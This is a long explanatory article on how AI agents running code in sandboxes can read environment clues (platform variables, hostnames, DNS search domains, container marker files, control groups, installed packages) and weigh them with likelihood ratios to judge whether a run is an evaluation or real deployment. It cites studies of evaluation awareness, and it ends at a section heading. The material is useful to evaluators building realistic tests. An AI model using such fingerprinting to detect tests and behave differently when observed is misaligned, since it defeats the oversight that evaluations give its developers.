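# Sandbox and environment fingerprinting by AI agents with code execution

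## Where an agent's code runs

Environment fingerprinting means identifying a computer system, or its type, from facts that a program running on it can read, such as file names, the operating system version, the processor model, and the route that network traffic takes. Malware authors have long used it to check whether their program is running on a victim's computer or on a machine where an analyst is watching it. An AI agent that can run commands can read the same facts, and may infer from them who is running it, on whose machines, for what purpose, and whether its actions have real effects.

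Much testing of AI models now consists of giving a model a task on a computer and recording what it does. If the model can tell the test machine from one used for real work, its behavior in the test is a less reliable guide to its behavior afterwards. Whether it can tell depends first on which programs sit between the model and the machine, who supplied them, and what passes through them.

### One command, there and back

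A language model only produces text. A developer turns it into an *agent* by running it in a loop where it can call tools, such as a command line, and read their output. The program that runs the loop, called the *harness*, sends the model its prompt, finds the tool calls in the model's text, runs them and returns the results. It also limits how many steps the agent may take and how long a command may run, and it controls which actions need a person's approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the harness so strongly that it describes an agent as a model working inside one, rather than a model with tools attached.

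*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent loop as a fourteen-line algorithm. The model has three tools, which run commands in bash (the usual Linux command line, or *shell*), edit files, and declare the task finished. At each turn, the model generates a tool call from the prompt and the history so far. The harness executes the call in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment for the agent's code, and adds the call and its result to the history. This repeats until the model calls the finishing tool or reaches the turn limit.

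The model can learn about the machine only from the prompt and the text its commands return. The prompt can reveal a good deal. For example, Cheng and colleagues told their models before the first command ran that the environment was a safe, isolated space for free exploration.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent starts with a one-line command that prints its inherited settings, the operating system version, the number of processors and the files in the current folder. Programmers type much the same command on any unfamiliar machine. The model writes the command as a tool call, and the harness passes it to the shell. The shell is a *process*, a running program with its own memory and ID number, and it starts other processes to carry out the command.

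Every process inherits *environment variables*, which are named pieces of text such as a database address, from the process that started it. A value set before the agent began therefore reaches every command the agent runs. A process depends for nearly everything else on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, devices and the network. The process makes requests to the kernel through *system calls* and prints the results. The harness collects the printed text, sometimes shortens it, and adds it to the history.

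Several parties have influenced that text by the time the model receives it. The table below lists them for the cloud version of the coding agent Claude Code, as an example, using details from Anthropic's setup guide, *Configure cloud environments*.

| Part of the exchange | Who supplies it | In a Claude Code cloud session |
|---|---|---|
| The command, and the reading of its result | Model developer | Anthropic's Claude model |
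| The tool, its limits, the form of the output | Harness author | The Claude Code program, also Anthropic's |
| Variables that identify the service | Sandbox platform | One variable marks the session as remote; another holds its ID |
| Operating system and standard tools | Sandbox platform | Ubuntu Linux 24.04 with common languages and databases |
| Processors and memory | Sandbox platform sets the share; cloud provider runs the hardware | About 4 virtual processors and 16 GB of memory |
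| Further variables, extra packages, network rules | Operator, who sets up and runs the agent | Values and a setup script from the environment's settings |
| The task and the project's files | User | A fresh copy of the user's code repository |

One organisation or person can fill several of these roles. A programmer who configures her own environment is both operator and user. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic is the model developer, harness author and sandbox platform. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, a customer organisation may route its sessions to its own infrastructure, which makes the customer the platform.

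The division goes further with Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent from the code-hosting company GitHub. According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, customers can use GitHub's machines, GitHub's machines inside a private network on Microsoft's Azure cloud, or their own machines. They can also replace GitHub's agent with OpenAI's Codex, which requires the customer's firewall to allow five additional addresses. A listing from inside such a machine could contain traces of OpenAI, GitHub, Microsoft and the customer, and an agent that recognised one of them would not know the other three from that alone.

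### What the code shares with the machine beneath

How much the code can read about the underlying machine depends mostly on which kernel handles its system calls.

Some agents run with no isolation. The "agent mode" in Microsoft's programming tools makes its edits directly in the user's own session, according to Microsoft's *Understanding and enabling the GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent*. Code run this way is on a real person's computer, with that computer's kernel, files and network. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists what is typically within reach on a developer's machine: the editor, the source code, and the SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers.

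Wang and Zheng's own tool is a process sandbox. It runs the agent's code as an ordinary process and has the kernel block whatever the rules forbid, so almost everything the code can still read comes from the real machine. The machine's reported memory is an exception, because the tool routes memory requests through a supervising program and can replace the kernel's figure with its own.

Processes in a *container* run on the kernel of the *host*, the machine that provides the container. The kernel gives them their own file tree, process list and network connections, and limits the memory and processor time they can use. The files come from an *image*, a packaged file system built beforehand. Because the container shares the host's kernel, its processes can read the host's kernel version and, by default, other host details such as the time since the machine last started.

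A *virtual machine* (VM) has its own kernel. A program on the host, the *hypervisor*, presents imitation hardware, and a complete second operating system, the *guest*, runs on it. Code inside the VM sees the guest's kernel version, which reveals nothing about the host's. The guest does run most of its instructions directly on the host's physical processor, and it constantly uses the hypervisor's imitation devices, which have their own names and peculiarities. A *microVM*, such as Amazon Web Services' Firecracker, is a virtual machine that starts quickly because it has only the few imitation devices a short task needs.

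The remaining design runs code on an imitation kernel instead of a shared kernel or a second real one. gVisor is a *user-space kernel*, meaning that it runs on the host as an ordinary program but does the work of a Linux kernel for the code inside it. Its central component, the Sentry, intercepts every system call and handles it with its own reimplementation of Linux, written in Go.

The project's documentation gives the example of a process requesting its own process ID. The Sentry looks the ID up in a table it keeps for the sandbox and returns it without any call reaching the host. The processes in that table do not appear in the host's own process list. Code inside the sandbox cannot use a Linux feature that the Sentry lacks, even if the host supports it.

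The substitution is also visible in the kernel log. In a demonstration by gVisor's makers, the host refuses an unprivileged request for the log. Inside gVisor, the same request returns a page of invented start-up messages, including "Starting gVisor..." and some jokes about spaghetti code, which change from one request to the next. However, gVisor intervenes only at system calls and certain memory events. Otherwise the code uses the processor freely, much as a guest in a virtual machine does.

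These arrangements can also be nested. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises that the software runs on virtual machines as well as on bare hardware. A Claude Code session is a virtual machine with the container software Docker installed for the agent's use. Code in such a container reads the version of the virtual machine's kernel. The "host" it can learn about is only the next layer down, and the physical machine and its owner may be two or three layers below that.

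### Isolation in ordinary use

This equipment is also used outside laboratories. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes what happens when a customer gives Codex a job in the cloud. Codex creates a container and copies the customer's repository into it. A setup script with internet access installs what the project needs. The platform then applies the agent's network settings, which block internet access by default, and removes the customer's secrets, such as passwords that only the setup script needed. The agent runs terminal commands in a loop, edits code and checks its work, then gives the customer an answer and a list of changed lines. The standard setting for paid work is therefore a disposable Linux container with somebody else's tools, no network access and no passwords, which could also describe a test environment.

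Anthropic's setup uses different components to similar effect. Each cloud session runs in a new virtual machine. By default, the machine can reach only approved addresses, mainly those of software repositories and cloud services, and its internet traffic goes through a proxy, a server that filters and records it. The user's real GitHub credentials stay outside the machine. If the user hasn't set an access token and the proxy handles the login, Anthropic puts a placeholder in the variable where a program would look for the token. An agent that took this obviously fake credential as proof that its task was staged would be wrong in every such session.

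Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. GitHub runs each job it hosts on a new virtual machine, except at the smallest, single-processor size, where the job runs in a container on a virtual machine shared with other jobs. The customer's choice of machine size can therefore change the kind of isolation, even when the same person is running the agent for the same purpose.

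Sandboxes start quickly enough to give every task its own. Wang and Zheng put the start-up time of a Docker container at about 300 milliseconds, of gVisor at about 200 and of a Firecracker microVM at about 100, compared with 6 for their own tool. gVisor's developers say instead that microVMs are slow to start and that gVisor needs only milliseconds. Both groups have a product to promote, and the figures depend on the machine and the configuration. The disagreement hardly matters for a task that lasts minutes. Wang and Zheng's complaint is about the narrower case of an agent on a developer's own computer that runs dozens of short commands a minute, each in a fresh sandbox, so that a delay of a third of a second per command becomes noticeable.

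Isolation alone doesn't show that an agent is being tested, because research and deployed agents use the same kinds of sandbox. Cheng and colleagues ran their experiments in an Ubuntu system in a Docker container, a setup that would be familiar to a Codex customer. The gVisor project offers its software for running agents' tools, code written by language models, and reinforcement learning environments, in which developers train models by trial and reward.

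The engineers who built these barriers also weren't trying to hide the environment from the code inside. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the primary goal as limiting exposure to bugs and attacks while letting most applications run. An application can identify exactly where it is running and still work well and do no harm, and often it needs to identify this. For example, Anthropic documents the variable that marks a session as remote so that customers' scripts can check it and install packages in the cloud but not on a laptop. The code inside thus gets some information about the outside through shared hardware and software, and some that engineers provided on purpose because the work required it.

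## What a fingerprint is and how much one clue proves

A *clue* is an observable fact about an environment that is more likely under one account of that environment than another. A missing internet connection is a clue that a machine is being used for a test only if test machines lack a connection more often than machines in ordinary use. An *environment fingerprint* is a set of clues that together identify an environment or the class it belongs to.

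*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines a fingerprint in the usual way, as a set of information that identifies a particular device or a particular running copy of an application. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026), an article about what testers of AI agents can learn from malware analysis, uses the term more loosely. It lists repeated checks of system properties, timing or tool behavior as signs of environment fingerprinting, although agents also need some of these checks for ordinary work.

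### One machine or a kind of machine

Two variables in a Claude Code cloud session show the difference between identifying an environment and classifying it. The variable that marks the session as remote has the same value in every cloud session, so it shows what kind of environment this is but not which one. The session ID is unique to one session, but it doesn't indicate the session's purpose unless the reader has a list of which IDs belong to tests.

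Cooper and colleagues use the term *anonymity set* for a group whose members have the same attributes, so that an observer can't tell them apart. An agent that reads only the remote marker knows that it is in the set of cloud sessions. That may be enough to tell it whether its actions have real effects, or it may be useless, depending on what else is in the set.

Clues also differ in where they come from. Some are *labels* that a person or program wrote, such as a hostname (the machine's name on a network), a folder name or a variable. Others are *properties* of the machine itself, such as the speed of its processor. gVisor has both kinds. The line "Starting gVisor..." in its kernel log is a label that its developers could delete in a minute. Its lack of some Linux features is a property, which they could change only by implementing those features.

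A label may contain an explicit statement of purpose, but it is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. People copy labels from old projects, forget to update them and sometimes forge them. Properties are much harder to forge, but they rarely indicate purpose, since a processor, for example, runs the same way whether or not its owner is conducting a test.

Properties can expose a false label. A web browser sends each website a line of text, the User Agent, that names the browser and its version. In his early 2010 study, *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?*, Eckersley found 378 browsers whose User Agents identified them as iPhones but which had Adobe's Flash plugin, which iPhones did not support. He also pointed out that machines with identical software, which his method could hardly tell apart, would often still differ in how fast their clocks ran.

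### Identifying bits

Eckersley was studying *browser fingerprinting*. W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025), a guide for people who write web standards, defines it as a site's ability to identify or re-identify a visiting user, browser or device from its settings or other observable characteristics. A site can use it to follow people who have deleted their cookies, the small files that normally serve this purpose. To compare how much each characteristic gives away, Eckersley used a measure from information theory:

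identifying information in bits = −log₂(share of environments with the clue)

A clue that half of all environments share gives 1 bit of information, because it halves the number of candidates. A clue that 1 in 1,024 share gives 10 bits, because it has the same effect as halving the candidates ten times, and a clue that all of them share gives none. A primer from the digital-rights group EFF applies the formula to people. Knowing that someone lives in a certain Louisville postcode with 452 residents gives 23.8 of the about 33 bits needed to single out one person on Earth.

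For a characteristic with many possible values, such as the list of installed fonts, researchers usually quote the *entropy*, which is the average number of bits over all browsers. In Eckersley's sample of 470,161 browsers, the plugin list averaged 15.4 bits, the time zone 3.0 bits, and whether the browser accepted cookies 0.35 bits. The whole fingerprint averaged at least 18.1 bits, and 83.6% of the browsers had a fingerprint that was unique in the sample.

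Entropy is an average, so it can hide large differences in how identifiable machines are. *Statistical anonymity* (2022) warns that an entropy of B bits is often misread as meaning that each value is shared by the total number of users divided by 2 to the power B, which is true only if the values are about equally common. If half of 1,024 machines give the same answer and the other half each give a different one, the entropy is 5.5 bits. The misreading would put every machine in a group of about 23, when half are in a group of 512 and each of the others is unique.

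The number of bits also depends on which machines are counted. Eckersley's visitors were unusually technical and concerned about privacy, and he thought it pointless to extrapolate from them to the world. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) compares his result with a later study of visitors to a popular French website, which found only 33.6% of fingerprints unique. A further study of the same site found 81% unique, but it read 216 characteristics, while the earlier one read 17. None of these percentages can be generalized to all browsers, and the same would be true of results from a survey of agents' sandboxes.

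A more basic limitation is that a clue can carry many bits without helping an agent tell what kind of environment it is in. Bits measure how far a clue narrows down a set of candidates, whatever those candidates are. A random session ID might carry 64 bits and identify its session beyond doubt, yet be no more likely in a test than in real work. Choosing between two accounts of an environment requires a measure that compares how likely the clue is under each.

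### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists measure the strength of evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, which *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

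Bayes' rule then gives the effect on belief. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Suppose that an agent's runs include one test for every four deployments, so that the odds of a test are 1 to 4, or 0.25, before the agent has looked at anything. It then finds that it is in a container, that there is no route to the internet, and that the hostname contains the name of an organisation that evaluates AI models. **All the figures in this table are invented.**

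| Clue | Share of tests | Share of deployments | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a test | Probability of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Container | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.275 | 22% |
| No internet route | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Hostname of an evaluation body | 5% | 0.05% | 100 | 96 | 99% |

A container barely changes the estimate, because nearly all tests and deployments run in one. The missing route makes a test and a deployment about equally likely. The hostname is decisive evidence of a test because it is so much rarer in deployments, even though only 5% of tests have it.

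A likelihood ratio applies only to the two hypotheses it compares. Running in a container might be strong evidence that an agent is in a cloud service rather than on somebody's laptop, because few people run everything on their laptop inside one. It could also be nearly decisive evidence of a sandbox, even though it is nearly worthless for detecting a test. An agent that uses the sandbox ratio to judge whether it is being tested will conclude that it is whenever it finds itself in a container.

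The ratio also doesn't show by itself how probable the hypothesis is. Under forensic guidance presented by NIST, the American standards institute, experts should assess the value of their findings rather than give an opinion on the competing accounts. A ratio of 100 means that the hostname is 100 times as likely in a test as in a deployment. Seeing the hostname makes a test 100 times as likely as a deployment only if the two were equally likely beforehand.

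*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports some real frequencies to compare with the invented 100, though they concern models' reactions rather than facts about machines. Models showed signs of *evaluation awareness*, meaning that they recognised or stated that they were being tested, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) as in production traffic. In simulated deployments, which imitate that traffic, the rates were close to those of production. Such a sign would therefore be strong evidence of a traditional evaluation but hardly any evidence of a simulated deployment, although both are tests.

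### Clues with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent within each group. The telling hostname must be equally common among test machines with and without an internet route, and the same must be true of deployment machines.

Suppose the agent also finds that it can't look up a web address and that a package fails to download. Both failures follow from the missing route, so they add no evidence. An agent that gave each of them a ratio of 3.5 would count the missing route three times and raise the probability of a test from 49% to 92% before it saw the hostname. The correct ratio for a further clue is how often it appears in tests that have the earlier clues, divided by how often it appears in deployments that have them. For a failed download on a machine with no route, that ratio is about 1.

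Identifying bits also can't simply be added together when clues overlap. In EFF's example, a star sign provides 3.6 bits alone but adds nothing once the birthday is known. If only the birth month is known to be December, learning that the person is a Capricorn still adds 1.6 bits. Bacis and colleagues measured Chrome browsers and found that language setting and keyboard layout overlapped, since manufacturers design many keyboards for one language. They estimated the overlap between pairs of characteristics and subtracted it from the total.

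The overlap can be large. Eckersley's eight averages add up to almost 56 bits, compared with the 18.1 he measured for the whole fingerprint. Part of the gap comes from his sample size, because a sample of 470,161 browsers can yield at most about 18.8 bits. But he also states that the components tend not to be independent, and that adding them is therefore wrong.

Dependence between clues occasionally makes a combination more informative than its parts. Many of Eckersley's browsers had Flash, and many didn't reveal their fonts, but the combination was rare because Flash normally supplied the font list. It revealed which people had installed a tool to block Flash. An agent's environment could contain similar mismatches, such as a machine presented as a busy company server that has no log entries older than an hour.

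### Numbers that nobody has

The worked example depends on knowing how common each clue is. The frequency of the rarest clue matters most and is the hardest to measure. If the hostname appears in 0.05% of deployments, someone who inspected 1,000 of them would probably not see it, and could easily not see it even if the true figure were 0.2%. If the true figure were 0.5%, the ratio would fall from 100 to 10 and the final probability from 99% to 91%.

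A deployment could also have such a hostname, because evaluation bodies use agents for their own programming. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took its examples of deployment from everyday use of Claude Code by staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. On that institute's machines, a hostname containing its name would be about as likely in ordinary work as in a test.

The starting odds are just as uncertain. The three ratios in the table multiply to 385, which is enough to turn starting odds of 1 to 4 into near certainty. If only one run in 1,000 were a test, the same clues would give a probability of 28%. An agent can't count its model's runs worldwide, and the odds vary with the task. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks, for which models are probably not yet deployed. A model given one of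 these tasks could reasonably suspect a test before running any commands.

Without counts, a model has to guess the ratios, and models guess differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an exchange about a profit-and-loss spreadsheet in which the request mentions that the final message will be graded. When asked whether the exchange came from a benchmark or from production, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a benchmark. GPT-5.4 answered that real work has review criteria too, and chose production. The models disagreed about how often a real client would mention grading, which none of them had measured. A single model can also be inconsistent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), models often called the services they reached real in one part of a transcript and simulated in another.

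Measurement can also show that an established clue is weaker than assumed. In *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) ran 269 established checks for virtual machines on three real Windows computers and seven analysis services, which run suspected malware and record what it does. Between 1.9% and 7.6% of the checks gave a positive result on the services. The average on the real computers was 9.1%, largely because Windows 11 turns on some of Microsoft's own virtualization features by default. Three computers with identical hardware are too few to establish a ratio, but they show that a positive result doesn't necessarily indicate an analysis sandbox.

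### Planted clues and missing ones

The ratios so far assume that nobody planted clues to influence the agent. Suppose that 60% of deployments and 2% of tests contain what look like customer records. Finding such records favors a deployment by 30 to 1. If testers learn this and put convincing records into 60% of their tests, the ratio falls to 1, and the records no longer help the agent tell a test from a deployment. Labels are the easiest clues to plant, since writing one takes a single line.

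A carelessly planted clue can expose the deception. Sui and colleagues imitated the traces that AI software leaves on a computer, starting with empty folders that had the right names. Simple checks of what was inside, or of whether a service answered properly, exposed four of the five imitations they examined. The fifth passed only because it was left over from a genuine installation. A folder without its usual contents is a mismatch, like an iPhone with Flash, and may be rarer, and so more informative, than either a genuine trace or no trace.

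The absence of a rare clue proves very little. In the worked example, 95% of tests and 99.95% of deployments do not have the hostname, so its absence has a ratio of 0.95. If an agent had reached 49% after the first two clues and then found an ordinary hostname, it should lower its estimate only to 48%. Finding a working internet route at the start would have been much stronger evidence. On the invented figures, 30% of tests and 80% of deployments have one, a ratio of about 0.38, so finding it would have lowered the probability of a test from 22% to 9%.

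The traces of AI software show the same asymmetry in real data. Sui and colleagues found twelve traces, including the settings folders of Claude Code and Cursor, that appeared on some of their real computers but on none of the analysis services. Finding one would be good evidence of a real computer, at least until the services start to imitate them. Finding none would be much weaker evidence of an analysis service. The researchers' own freshly installed Windows computer had none of the twelve, and a survey they cite found that 62% of professional developers use an AI coding assistant. Even if all of those users had a trace on their computers and no analysis service ever did, the other 38% of developers would have none, so finding none would favor an analysis service over a developer's computer by a ratio of only about 2.6.

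## Labels left in files, variables and installed software

Most of the labels on an agent's machine are there for other programs. Platforms and container software write them so that scripts can pick the right settings, and administrators choose names that help them match log entries to machines. An agent comes across these labels when it lists its variables or opens a settings file during ordinary work.

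### Variables that platforms set

A process inherits a copy of its parent's environment variables, according to *environ(7)* in the Linux man-pages. It can change or clear that copy, which affects the processes it starts afterwards but not its parent.

CoreWeave, a cloud company, gives each of its sandboxes a variable called `CW_SANDBOX_ID` so that code can identify which sandbox it is running in. According to CoreWeave's *Environment variables*, customers commonly use it to tag log entries. The company warns them not to take the ID from the hostname, which begins with the ID but ends in a generated suffix that changes if the sandbox's containers restart. The variable keeps its value for the life of the sandbox.

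The variable is stable, but code inside the sandbox can't rely on it. A customer can set it to any text or leave it blank, so CoreWeave calls it "advisory metadata" and tells customers not to use it for logins or audits. Copies can also go out of date, because a sandbox restored from a saved file system gets a new ID, while its files may still contain the old one. An agent that finds two different IDs might suspect tampering when the customer only restored a backup.

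Modal, another sandbox provider, doesn't let customers override its variables in their Modal settings. Modal's *Environment variables* lists variables that identify the sandbox, the image, the region and the cloud company whose hardware Modal is renting. A program inside the sandbox can still change its own copy of these variables, and anyone can create variables with the same names on a laptop.

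The provider E2B sets `E2B_SANDBOX` to "true" so that processes can check whether they are in one of its virtual machines. E2B's *Environment variables* page also lists a sandbox ID and a template ID. The template ID is the same in every sandbox that a customer starts from one template, so it links runs with different sandbox IDs. When customers use E2B's command line, the same labels appear as hidden files instead of variables, so an agent that looked only at its variables would miss them.

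Variables like these are almost conclusive evidence of the platform but poor evidence of a test, since the platform sets them for every customer. The word "sandbox" in a variable's name refers to the product. Ordinary hosting services label their containers too. Cloudflare's *Environment Variables* lists variables for the country and region where a container runs, and Google Cloud's *Container contract* lists one for the name the customer gave the service. A name such as "agent-eval" would reveal much more than Google's own labels do.

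An agent's shell also doesn't always inherit variables that identify a container. systemd is the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. Its document *The Container Interface* says container software should put its own name in a variable called `container`, but only for the first process in the container. It also says later processes generally don't inherit the variable, so its absence from an agent's shell is hardly any evidence against a container.

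### Hostnames, user accounts and DNS settings

Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, groups them into *pods*. By default, a container's hostname is the name of its pod, according to Kubernetes' *Container Environment*, but the operator can choose a different one. Administrators usually name pods after the program that runs in them, so the hostname often indicates what the container is running.

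What a hostname reveals depends on the habits of whoever chose it. Three hostnames appear in *Allow mounting -v /run:/run without leaking .containerenv file to the host* (Stransky, 2022), a report of a fault in the container program Podman, and in the comments below it. An outsider could learn nothing from `dendrit`. The name `kvm-07-guest25` suggests a guest on the hypervisor KVM. `undercloud1702-0.redhat.local` contains the names of the company Red Hat and of a component of the cloud software its engineers were deploying. Engineers used all three machines to reproduce, document or check the fault, but none of the hostnames contains the word "test".

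Usernames can also be clues to the environment. A laptop account often has its owner's name, while the example in E2B's documentation is `user` on a machine called `e2b`. A login program normally sets the variables for the username and home folder, but according to Linux man-pages, switching to the administrator account can leave the previous user's name in place. The variables may therefore not match the user running the current command.

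The file `/etc/resolv.conf` contains the machine's settings for DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. These settings include *search domains*, which are endings the machine adds to short names. In a Kubernetes pod, the search domains include the pod's *namespace*, a named division of the cluster. Kubernetes' *DNS for Services and Pods* gives the example of a pod in the namespace `test` that expands `data` to `data.test.svc.cluster.local`. The namespace stays the same when an administrator replaces the pod, so it is usually more stable than the hostname.

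The same line may identify the cloud provider and the customer. A sample in Kubernetes' *Debugging DNS Resolution* includes `google.internal` and a second Google address with a placeholder for the customer's project ID. Names of organisations and projects deserve an operator's attention because an agent may use them. The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name.

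Search domains are easy to misread. A namespace called `test` is usually for trying out software before release, and an agent that repairs something there may be doing real work for a customer. Podman bases a container's DNS file on the host's, so the search domain in a container on a consultant's laptop could be that of whichever office network the consultant was using. Kubernetes can also pass on the underlying machine's settings or use a list that the operator supplies.

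A Kubernetes container also receives variables that list the services running in its namespace when it was created. They can reveal what else the operator runs, but Kubernetes doesn't update them in a running container, so a listed service may no longer be running. Walker's *dot dockerenv* gives one of these variables, `KUBERNETES_SERVICE_HOST`, as the most common sign of Kubernetes. A folder of credentials issued by Kubernetes also identifies it.

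### Markers, control groups and mounts

Docker puts an empty file called `/.dockerenv` in each container, and Podman puts one at `/run/.containerenv`. According to Podman's manual, the file is there so that programs can tell they are running in a container. Ordinary software checks for this often enough that systemd includes a tool to identify the type of container or virtual machine.

Stransky's report shows how such a file can mislead. Some of Red Hat's containers shared the host's `/run` folder, so when Podman wrote its marker there, the file also appeared on the host. Before the container ran, systemd's tool had correctly found no virtualization on the host. Afterwards, both that tool and Red Hat's subscription manager identified the host as a Podman container. Podman's developers fixed this by not creating the marker when a container shares that folder, so some real containers now have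 no marker.

The Linux kernel uses *control groups* to limit the memory and processor time of groups of processes. It gives the path of each process's group in a file. According to the programming site BestHub, this path typically contains the word "docker" and the container's ID when the process runs in Docker. The word identifies the type of environment, and the ID, which changes from one container to the next, identifies the specific container. Many current systems hide the path by giving each container its own view of the groups, so a bare `/` in this file is not evidence of a physical machine.

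The *mount table* lists the file systems attached to the machine's folder tree, with their types and options. It can indicate a container because systemd asks container software to make `/sys`, the folder that represents the machine's devices, read-only. This clue is hard to remove because several parts of systemd leave device management to the host when `/sys` is read-only. If an operator made the folder writable to disguise a container, those parts would start and compete with the host for control of the devices.

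Mount tables can also contain folder paths from the host, and a path through somebody's home folder includes a username. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, guards against a similar leak in the task description. It gives the model only fields from an approved list, and removes the part of each entry that holds host paths and database addresses. An approved list is safer than a list of forbidden fields because a field added later stays hidden by default. The approved list doesn't affect paths the model can read elsewhere on the machine.

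Containers include some host details for convenience. systemd's documentation suggests copying the host's time zone into the container and defines a standard location for a file describing the host's operating system. A container may therefore show the local time of the laptop it runs on, even if its image was built in another country. The time zone would reveal little about a rented server, since administrators commonly set servers to universal time regardless of location.

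### The harness's settings and the project's history

The harness also adds labels. Claude Code sets the variable `CLAUDECODE` to 1 in the processes it starts, so that scripts can detect that an agent is running them. Anthropic's *Environment variables* notes that extensions for code editors also set it in the editor's built-in terminal. Commands that a person types there would also run with the variable set, so it doesn't prove that an agent started them.

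Claude Code's settings files reveal more about people, because each file's location depends on whom it applies to. A file in the home folder applies to one user in every project, a file in the project folder applies to everyone who works on that project, and an administrator can deploy settings for a whole organisation. In the cloud version, the project's file arrives with the repository but the user's personal file stays on their own computer, so a missing personal file doesn't mean there is no user.

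A label's value can be as misleading as its name. In Claude Code, 0 means off for most on-off variables, but a few, including `IS_DEMO`, turn a feature on when set to any value, even 0. An agent that took an `IS_DEMO` value of 0 to mean it was not in a demonstration would be misreading the setting.

The project's history often contains the most names. The version-control program Git records the author, email address, date and description of every change, or *commit*. According to Anthropic, commits from Claude Code's cloud sessions include a link to the session by default, though customers can turn this off. An agent that later works on the same project can use these links to see which changes came from Claude, and in which sessions. The links refer only to those earlier sessions, and they stay the same when someone copies the repository into a test.

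An old version of a repository can be a sign of a benchmark, but programmers also fix old versions for customers who still use them. The containers in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) hold a public project at a commit with a known security flaw, and that commit may be years behind the current version. Red Hat's engineers, for example, copied the fix for the Podman fault from version 4.2 into 4.1 for customers still using the older version.

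A better clue in the same containers is a folder called `/ssebench`, which holds information about each test case. By default the agent cannot read the correct patch or the developers' own test. On Linux, however, blocking access to a folder's contents doesn't normally hide its name, so the agent can still see the word "bench" at the top of the file tree even when the answers are fully protected.

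### What the installed software shows

A container image consists of layers, each of which can leave packages, files and variables behind. The patching benchmark's images, for example, start with the tools for one programming language, then add the project and its dependencies, and finally the agent's software. Modal's documentation mentions a `GPG_KEY` variable that comes with one of its standard images, so a variable may have been set by an image author with no connection to the operator.

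The list of installed packages usually identifies the Linux distribution and narrows down the base image. It also gives the earliest possible build date for the image, which cannot predate the release of its newest package. The run may happen long after that date. Even in a new Claude Code cloud session, the customer's extra packages come from a saved copy that Anthropic rebuilds roughly every seven days, and the base system underneath can be older.

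The installed tools are a clue to a machine's intended work. A Claude Code cloud machine has tools for Python, JavaScript, Ruby, PHP, Java, Go, Rust and C, and two database systems. Few programmers need all of these for one project, so the list suggests a platform meant for any customer. The patching benchmark's single-language images suggest one particular job, but so would an image that a company had built for its own product.

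Missing tools can suggest a test when the task seems to need them. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) asked agents to find inputs that trigger known security flaws, on a machine without a compiler or Python. The researchers deliberately left these out so that agents couldn't try inputs privately and the number of inputs they submitted to the scoring server would measure their strategy. A programmer with the same job would probably install a compiler first, so its absence suggests a test. Its absence would mean little if the agent only had to run a finished program, because companies often leave compilers out of production images to make them smaller and safer.

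The researchers did not fully control what the environment contained. In one of the ten tasks, the project's files included a folder from an earlier build, because somebody had archived the project after compiling the program. In 27 of the 36 runs on that task, the agents ran the program from this folder and could therefore try an input before submitting it, which changed what the test measured. Leftover files like these can also show how a task was made.

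Finally, a machine may show no sign that anyone has used it. Malware authors look for this because a victim's computer has normally been in use for months. It is much weaker evidence for an agent, because a paying customer's agent normally gets a machine like this too. In a Claude Code cloud session, the user gets no shell on the machine, so there is no reason to expect a history of typed commands. Programs and settings from the user's own computer are missing unless they are part of the repository. Databases are installed but not running, and the saved copy of the environment keeps files but not running programs.

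The table lists who is responsible for each clue and how easily an operator could remove it.

| Clue | Author | What it identifies | Ease of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform variables | Sandbox platform | Platform, template, single sandbox | Easy on CoreWeave; Modal reserves the names |
| Service names in variables | Operator | Workload and related services | Easy to rename |
| Hostname | Platform or operator | Workload, organisation or single sandbox | Easy, often one setting |
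| Username | Image author or user | A person, or only a generic account | Easy, but file paths may repeat it |
| DNS search domains | Kubernetes or container software | Namespace, network, cloud provider, project | Moderate; short internal names rely on them |
| Marker file | Docker or Podman | Container software | Easy, but programs that check for it may fail |
| Control-group path | Container software | Container software and single container | Easy where the system can hide it |
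| Mount table | Container software and operator | Type of isolation, host folders | Hard; host paths are easier to change |
| Harness variables and settings | Harness author, user or organisation | Harness, project, organisation | Hard if the harness needs them |
| Commit history | Programmers and earlier agents | Project, people, dates | Easy to delete, but the gap is noticeable |
| Installed packages | Image author and operator | Base image, earliest build date, type of task | Hard; the task may need them |
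| No personal files or shell history | Nobody | A new or automated machine | Hard; someone must invent a believable past |

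## What hardware, the kernel and timing show

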